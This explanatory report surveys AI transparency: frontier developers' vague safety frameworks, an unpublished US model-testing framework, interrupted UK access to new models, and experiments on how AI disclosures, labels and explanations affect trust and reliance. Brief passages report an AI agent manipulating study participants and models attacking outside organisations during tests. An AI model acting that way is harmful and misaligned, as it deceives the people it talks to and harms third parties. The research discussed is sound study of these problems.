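| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

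A large part of the problem was vague wording, which leaves outsiders unable to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, so they could all become less careful together without breaking their promises. Some had weakened their commitments without a clear justification.

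The scores describe documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its document suggests. Scoring also involves judgment, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They worked at SaferAI, a group that campaigns for stricter risk management, and based their criteria on an earlier proposal whose lead author, Campos, is one of them. Raters with other priorities might have reached different figures. But Stelling and colleagues published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so a company that disagrees can identify exactly where. Unrealistic standards are also an unlikely explanation for the gap between the median and the ceiling, since each promise that counts towards the ceiling had already been made by at least one competitor.

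Since the study, California's SB 53 has introduced fines of up to $1 million for large developers that violate their own frameworks. This gives precise promises much more force than vague ones, because a company that says it "may consider" a pause has broken no promise if it carries on. The law could even encourage vagueness, since clear promises are easier to break. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models partly avoids this problem by requiring companies that sign it to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria.

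### The unpublished US framework

Under the federal government's voluntary framework for testing frontier models, officials may test a model thoroughly, but the public cannot know what a pass means. On 4 August 2026 the White House presented the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026).

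People briefed on the framework told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also reports that the framework excludes open models, which anyone can download.

More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the AI review framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports their argument that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories, because officials had left most smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. A small company that doesn't know the threshold can't tell whether its next model will cross it, and may have to plan for a delay of up to 30 days that doesn't happen.

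On 1 September the campaign group Protect Democracy sued several government offices under the Freedom of Information Act. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products, without oversight from Congress or the public. The executive order rules out compulsory permits, so this claim may overstate the government's formal power. But without the text, outsiders can't tell how voluntary the arrangement is in practice.

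The government soon handed over 132 pages, but it had redacted nearly everything of interest, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The people who received the documents were able and willing to examine them, but the redactions left almost nothing to examine. The framework was still unpublished when Conner wrote about it in mid-October.

Even readers with the full text might want someone else to check how officials apply it. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the tests. These centres have secure buildings and qualified staff, and they don't depend on money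 from AI developers. They would be less independent of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them and already has contracts with them. The federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a "trusted partner" with early access to models, which would be useful no matter who assessed the tests.

### Britain's interrupted access

Outside testers also need access to the models. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had reportedly asked both companies not to share the models with the UK AI Security Institute until US authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. A US official explained the request by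 saying that the companies are American and that the government had the same policy for every new frontier model.

Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports another reason, which is that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. This is sensible if a model can find weaknesses in government computers, but it justifies a short delay better than it justifies letting the models go on sale before the British testers had seen them.

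The institute could still use the public versions, as any customer can, but its experts learn much more from versions with some safeguards switched off. If they find a fault before release, the developer can still change its plans.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) describes the change as giving developers more freedom to cooperate with Britain. The change does not oblige them to cooperate, so the institute's early access still depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests. The September request also showed that a foreign government can interrupt that access. The institute has published unflattering results, including several about these same companies, so there is no good reason to distrust its past work. But a tester in its position might be tempted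 to soften its criticism, and a legal right of access would protect its future work better.

### The case for secrecy

Some secrecy makes tests more reliable. If the government published the exact hacking tasks in its benchmark, a developer could train its model on them, and the model's score would no longer indicate how it handles unfamiliar targets. Attackers could also study the tasks for ideas. Developers also have secrets to protect. The executive order requires confidentiality and intellectual-property protections for any model that companies submit, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Without these protections, a company might decline to join a voluntary scheme, and then nobody outside the company would test its model.

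These are good reasons for withholding particular details, but not the whole framework. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the benchmarks classified but publishing a test, based on computing power or capability, that developers can use to determine whether the government will review their model. Attackers would learn almost nothing from this test.

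In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) argues that the safety benchmarks themselves should be public and interpretable. Taylor set up the US government's centre for AI standards and now runs an AI company. Public benchmarks would let independent researchers repeat the government's tests, but developers could also train their systems to pass them. Exam boards have long handled the same problem by publishing the syllabus, the marking scheme and old papers, and keeping only the next paper secret. A government could likewise publish the types of task, how many there are and how it scores them, and release old tasks once the weaknesses they exploit have been fixed.

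The maker of the ranking tool can decide what to publish by asking whether the scores would become more or less accurate if every applicant knew it. Applicants who learn that the tool misreads two-column layouts will switch to one column, which will make the scores more accurate. But if they learn that the word "leadership" adds four points, everyone will write it, and the scores will become less accurate. The company can therefore keep the exact weights secret and still publish error rates for each layout and group, since those rates would be of little use to a cheat or a competitor.

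An auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement can examine the weights and publish only a verdict. The applicants would then rely on the auditor to judge everything they can't see, so the auditor's independence matters more as the company discloses less. If the company wants to keep nearly everything secret, it could let a union or another group that represents jobseekers choose the auditor.

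## Does openness build trust, and is that trust deserved?

To study some of the steps between testing an AI system and people trusting it, researchers can tell some people about the system, tell others nothing, and compare the two groups. Most of these experiments concern notices that someone used AI, labels on articles and pictures, or explanations of a system's answers. The results can look contradictory, partly because the studies measure different things.

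### Three outcomes that studies often mix

- **Stated trust** is what people say about a system, usually on a questionnaire.
- **Reliance** is what they do, such as how often they follow its advice.
- **Appropriate reliance** means following the advice when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

Suppose the ranking tool advises recruiters to invite or reject each of 100 applicants, and 80 of its answers are right. The software company then adds a short explanation to each answer, with these invented results:

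| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters' average trust in the tool, out of 7 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Answers they followed, out of 100 | 84 | 94 |
| Right answers they followed, out of 80 | 76 | 78 |
| Wrong answers they overruled, out of 20 | 12 | 4 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 88 | 82 |

The explanations raised both trust and reliance, but the recruiters made six more mistakes. A company that only surveyed its customers, or counted how often they accepted the advice, would think the explanations had worked.

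The same change in behaviour could help if the tool were more accurate. The explanations made recruiters 2.5 percentage points more likely to follow a right answer and 40 points less likely to overrule a wrong one. If a is the share of the tool's answers that are right, the share of correct decisions changes by 0.025a − 0.4(1 − a), which is positive only if the tool is right more than about 94% of the time. Even then, recruiters would catch fewer of the tool's errors. If most of those errors involve two-column CVs, applicants who use that layout would keep losing out.

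Critics also consider self-reported trust unreliable and prone to bias, so *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, a 2026 experiment on explanations, measured reliance instead of using questionnaires. The paper also notes that people can misinterpret the questions.

### Telling people that someone used AI

*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that openness can backfire. In 13 experiments, participants consistently placed less trust in people and organisations that disclosed using AI than in those that did not. More than 5,000 people took part, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Students' trust fell by 16% when they learned that a professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Gentler disclosures,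 such as saying that AI had only proofread the text or that a person had reviewed it, still reduced trust.

In a follow-up published in 2026, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann looked for the cause by asking people about an acquaintance, a manager who used ChatGPT for hiring decisions. They analysed the answers of the 76 who had concerns. Some called the practice unusual or insincere. Others thought the manager was neglecting her work, including one who accused her of "outsourcing her job to an unreliable piece of technology".

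In the second part, 94 people read a dismissal letter from a managing director. Those who saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT gave him an average trust score of 2.38, and the others gave him 2.81. The difference was 0.46 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary). With so few people, the true effect could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.87 standard deviations, though a further experiment found the same pattern.

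The penalty may depend on how familiar AI is to the people judging. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, asked 447 software engineers at Microsoft to review the same four pieces of code. Randomly assigned labels described the author as junior or senior and as having used AI or not. The AI label lowered ratings of the author's competence by only 0.07 standard deviations, which could easily be chance, but the "junior" label did lower ratings.

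Almost 98% of these engineers used AI to write code themselves. An earlier study by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, which Butler and colleagues summarise, did find a penalty of 0.31 standard deviations. The penalty was 0.46 among reviewers who had not adopted AI and 0.02 among those who had.

The Microsoft result has some weaknesses. The label was part of a short message beside the code, and the researchers did not check whether each engineer noticed it. Most of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools and would benefit if disclosure were harmless. The researchers measured judgments of code and competence, whereas Schilke and Reimann measured trust.

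Still, Gai's split between adopters and non-adopters supports the same conclusion, and it comes from another company in another country. Schilke and Reimann found that the penalty was smaller, but still present, among people with favourable views of technology. In a piece for the University of Arizona, they wrote that it is unclear whether the penalty will fade as AI spreads. If an employer announces a ranking tool today, its applicants will probably react less calmly than Microsoft's engineers did, because many applicants will never have used such a tool.

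### Labels on articles, stories and advertisements

Many experiments recruit volunteers from online panels, who may not resemble the public. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) used a random sample of 3,861 British adults. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC page. For about half, the article ended with a small "AI" icon and a sentence attributing the article to ChatGPT.

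The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, about 4% of the range. It also made readers less interested in the policy, but had no detectable effect on their support for it or on their general worry about misinformation. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them*, reported a similar result from more than 1,500 Americans. Most believed the labels, but messages labelled as AI-generated persuaded them as much as those labelled as an expert's work. A label can evidently make a text seem less accurate without making it less persuasive.

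Labels can affect behaviour in other settings. MediaCat's *AI disclosure* describes research in which disclosing AI in advertisements cut click-through rates by 2.23 percentage points. How much that matters depends on the starting rate. An advertiser would lose less than a quarter of its clicks if the rate fell from 10% to about 7.8%, but nearly three-quarters if it fell from 3% to about 0.8%.

The evidence on creative writing is mixed. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) found that people consistently rated writing lower when they believed AI had written it or helped. The research covered 16 experiments and more than 27,000 people, according to *The authenticity penalty* (2026), and several attempts to reduce the effect failed. *Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable effect among 254 readers of short fiction, but its sample was too small to detect a small penalty,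 so the two results may not conflict. Readers who disliked AI were less willing to recommend the labelled stories, while those who liked it showed little or no penalty.

#### Effects on items without a label

Labels can also change how people judge unlabelled content. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment on news claims with pictures, in which labels on AI-generated pictures made people less likely to believe false claims. But the labels also made people doubt true claims shown with a labelled picture, and more readily believe false claims when the picture was made by a person.

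When only some items are labelled, people find the unlabelled ones more credible, which researchers call the implied truth effect. It persists even after the labelling policy is explained to them, according to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), which reviews earlier work on labels. Job applicants might similarly assume that a person reads every CV at any employer that doesn't mention AI. If only honest employers disclose their tools, applicants may prefer employers that hide theirs.

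#### How far the results apply to the public

Public awareness of AI affects these results. In mid-2024, Wang and colleagues asked half their sample how much they had heard or read about generative AI in the past few months. Some 53% said a small amount or less, or weren't sure. This half was also given a short text about how AI writes news, and the label had a smaller effect on how accurate they thought the news was. This suggests that the label might do less to lower perceived accuracy as people learn more about AI, and awareness has grown a great deal since 2024.

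Much of the evidence also comes from a few rich countries. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) notes that the disclosure experiments it reviews used American, Dutch and British samples. Trusting News' *New research* describes a wider project that tested disclosures in real stories with 10 newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland. Many readers were already uneasy about AI, and this affected how they saw its use in journalism.

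### How much to explain

If a bare notice lowers trust, a fuller account might restore it. Kizilcec, in *How Much Information?*, tested this in 2016 on people whom an algorithm had actually judged. In an online course, classmates graded one another's essays, and an algorithm then adjusted the grades for harsh or lenient markers. Kizilcec randomly gave 103 learners one of three amounts of information and measured their trust on a scale from 0 to 6:

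| What learners saw | Average trust if the grade was lower than expected | Average trust if it was about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| The grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| The grade and how the adjustment worked | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| All that, plus the classmates' original grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Disappointed learners trusted the system most when they saw how the adjustment worked but not the original grades. The usual summary is that some explanation restored trust and further explanation removed it. One possible reason is that seeing the original grades drew learners' attention back to the disappointing result.

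However, the table supports a weaker conclusion. When learners saw only their grade, satisfied learners trusted the system 1.16 points more than disappointed ones. Explaining the adjustment almost closed the gap, but only 0.70 points of the change came from higher trust among disappointed learners. The rest came from lower trust among satisfied learners, though Kizilcec attached no importance to that drop, which may be due to chance. Some of the six groups must have had fewer than 20 people. The experiment didn't test whether the disappointed learners' grades were right, so it can't show whether the restored trust was deserved.

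Newer work also suggests that detail can lower trust. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, showed 40 readers news stories with different amounts of information about how journalists had used AI. Only detailed disclosures lowered trust, but both short and detailed ones made readers check sources more often. That is a good result for a publisher who wants readers to verify what they read, even though the detailed version would be a failure if judged by trust alone. The study is small and needs repeating.

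Explaining how an AI system works is different from disclosing that someone used AI, and it is associated with slightly higher trust on average. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust. Differences in explainability therefore account for only about 4% of the differences in trust (0.20 squared). Two-thirds of the studies measured trust with surveys, so the result mostly concerns the trust people report.

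Atf and Lewis also describe a project in Vienna where residents helped create a platform that showed their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed account of the calculations, but it had little effect on their trust. They trusted the platform mainly because they believed researchers had built it, not a company seeking profit. Likewise, a clear explanation of a hiring tool may do little to build trust among applicants who think the employer only wants to save money.

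### Explanations and wrong answers

For recruiters, it matters more whether an explanation helps them catch the tool's mistakes. An influential experiment, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), asked people to judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, and to answer questions from a law-school entrance test. The researchers paid them more for better results. About 100 people took part in each condition.

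On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI was right 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. When they also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words that most supported the answer, accuracy was 88%.

The average combined two opposite effects on the beer reviews and the law-school questions. Explanations of the AI's answer made people more likely to agree with it whether it was right or wrong, which improved their results when it was right and worsened them when it was wrong. The researchers also tried showing arguments for the two most likely answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with it less readily in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

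Later experiments broadly confirm that explanations add little. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles on tasks where people choose between set answers. In a comparison with 7,706 participants, adding explanations to the AI's advice raised accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Advice with explanations raised accuracy by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help, enough to reach about the 70th percentile, so most of the gain came from the advice.

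Even 0.09 may be too high. Studies with a high risk of bias, for example because of how they assigned people to groups, found an average gain of 0.28. Those with a low risk found 0.05, which was not statistically significant. Haag left out ranking tasks, so the figures apply better to a tool that advises "invite" or "reject" than to one that ranks 300 applicants.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, an experiment published in November 2026, explanations raised appropriate reliance overall by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented its advice. But people overruled wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

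*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) suggests this happens because people treat having an explanation as a sign of competence and don't examine its content. It cites research in which people did best on the AI's wrong answers when using the designs they liked and trusted least. It recommends requiring users to answer a question, such as why the AI's advice might be wrong, before they can accept the advice. Recruiters would probably find this step annoying, and the software company might remove it in response to a satisfaction survey.

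The results are not all discouraging:

- In *Knowing (not) to know*, experts made predictions and could hand any of them over to an AI. Those who first saw explanations of its logic judged their own performance more accurately and delegated more often.
- *Improving understanding and trust in AI* found that one kind of explanation increased reliance, but only when people could see all the information about a case. It gave a range of values that would have changed the AI's answer, such as "six to eight years of experience".
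- Cau and Spano (2025) found that the effect depended on the user. When the AI was wrong and unsure, explanations reduced over-reliance among people who don't enjoy demanding thought, but increased it among those who do.

The effects of explanations vary so much between tasks and people that the software company can't safely copy one that worked elsewhere. It could test its own explanation by planting wrong scores, as in the test for automation bias, and comparing how many of those scores recruiters correct with and without the explanation.

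### Certificates, audits and incident reports

Certificates are meant for people who have no time to study explanations. For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about labels showing that an AI system had passed an audit. The labels increased trust and willingness to use AI, especially when more was at stake. Interviewees thought labels could ease worries about privacy more readily than worries about how well a system works.

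*Beyond Black Boxes* (2026) also found that certification labels increase adoption by raising trust. In *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), an interview study, trust in AI labels depended most on how usable the labels were and how credible the responsible authority was. Interviewees disagreed on whether developers should certify themselves.

This is good evidence that certificates can raise stated trust and make people more willing to use a system, but not that people then rely more on good systems than on bad ones. The same label would probably raise trust in a poor hiring tool if the certifier approved it, so how informative the label is depends on how well the audit screens out poor tools.

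In an experiment reported in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), participants gave up some of their own money to punish others for using a language model on a task, and punished heavy users more. They punished people who reported low use more harshly than people whose low use they could observe. Being open was not enough, apparently because participants suspected the reports were false. A company that publishes its own error rate may face the same suspicion, which an auditor with access to the test records could reduce.

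In Schilke and Reimann's 13 experiments, people who disclosed their AI use lost trust, but those exposed by someone else lost more. If the same applies to accidents, a company that reports its own incident will lose less trust than one caught hiding it. The comparison is loose, because drafting a letter with ChatGPT is very different from breaking into another company's computers.

A company may also keep more trust by hiding an accident than by disclosing it, even if being caught would be worse. Suppose it loses one point of trust if it discloses the accident and two if it is caught hiding it (invented figures). A company that cares only about trust will then hide the accident if it thinks the chance of exposure is below 50%. That chance can be low: when Anthropic contacted two organisations that its models had attacked during tests, neither had noticed. This is a strong reason for compulsory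 incident reports and for penalties large enough to outweigh the benefit of staying silent.

### Whether the lost trust was deserved

These experiments could mean that openness has failed, because it was meant to build trust and often reduces it, or that it has succeeded, because people had been trusting something they knew too little about. A fall in average trust fits both readings, so telling them apart requires comparing how openness changes trust in systems that deserve it and in systems that don't.

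Suppose applicants rate their trust in two hiring tools on a scale from 1 to 7. One tool is careful and the other careless, and the figures are again invented:

| What applicants learn | Trust in the careful tool | Trust in the careless tool | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| That the employer uses AI | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Each tool's error rate, confirmed by an auditor | 5.5 | 3.0 | 4.25 |

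A researcher who looked only at average trust would recommend telling applicants nothing, because the bare notice and the error rates both lower it. The error rates lower it the most, but they are the only information that helps applicants tell the tools apart. The bare notice lowers trust in both tools equally.

Most disclosure experiments can't fill in such a table. They show everyone the same work and change only the label, so that any difference in response must come from the label. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* points out that this design can't measure the effect of who or what made the work. For example, Wang and colleagues can show that a label made an article seem less accurate, but not whether readers would have doubted a bad article more than a good one.

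The experiment on news pictures did vary whether the claims were true, and its results support the pessimistic view of bare labels. People became more sceptical of some true claims and more willing to believe some false ones. A label saying that AI made something is weak evidence about whether it is true, and people gave the label too much weight.

Information about an actual fault seems to work better. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people talked to an AI agent that was trying to manipulate them, and some saw warnings that exposed its tactics. The warnings reduced how far the agent shifted people's beliefs. They also lowered trust in its good intentions by 0.84 standard deviations, a loss of trust that was deserved and that protected people. Ratings of the agent's ethics fell by 0.85 and ratings of its capability by only 0.52, so people reasonably distinguished between its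 skill and how it used that skill.

But both groups talked to a manipulative agent, so the experiment can't show whether people would also have turned against an honest agent that carried a false warning. Trust in AI as a whole also fell in both groups, so one dishonest system can reduce trust in honest ones, with or without a warning.

A person can also have good reasons to trust someone less for using AI, even if the result is just as good. The people who objected to a manager's use of ChatGPT in hiring were partly complaining that she owed candidates her own attention. If an employer promises applicants that a person will consider them carefully and then lets a tool reject most of them, it has broken that promise however accurate the tool is. The applicants could reasonably consider their loss of trust deserved, even though it would not be if judged only by the tool's accuracy.

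Bare notices and labels lower trust without helping people judge quality, which fits the pessimistic reading fairly well. The optimistic reading fits cases where people get specific information about a real fault, though much less evidence supports it. A bare notice can still be worth giving, because applicants who don't know a tool is being used can't ask for a person to check its decision.

The software company could test its disclosures by describing an error-prone version of the tool to one group of volunteers and a more accurate version to another. It would tell each group the true error rate and ask whether they would let the tool score their application. If the same share of both groups agreed, the disclosure would not have helped them choose, however much they said they trusted the tool.
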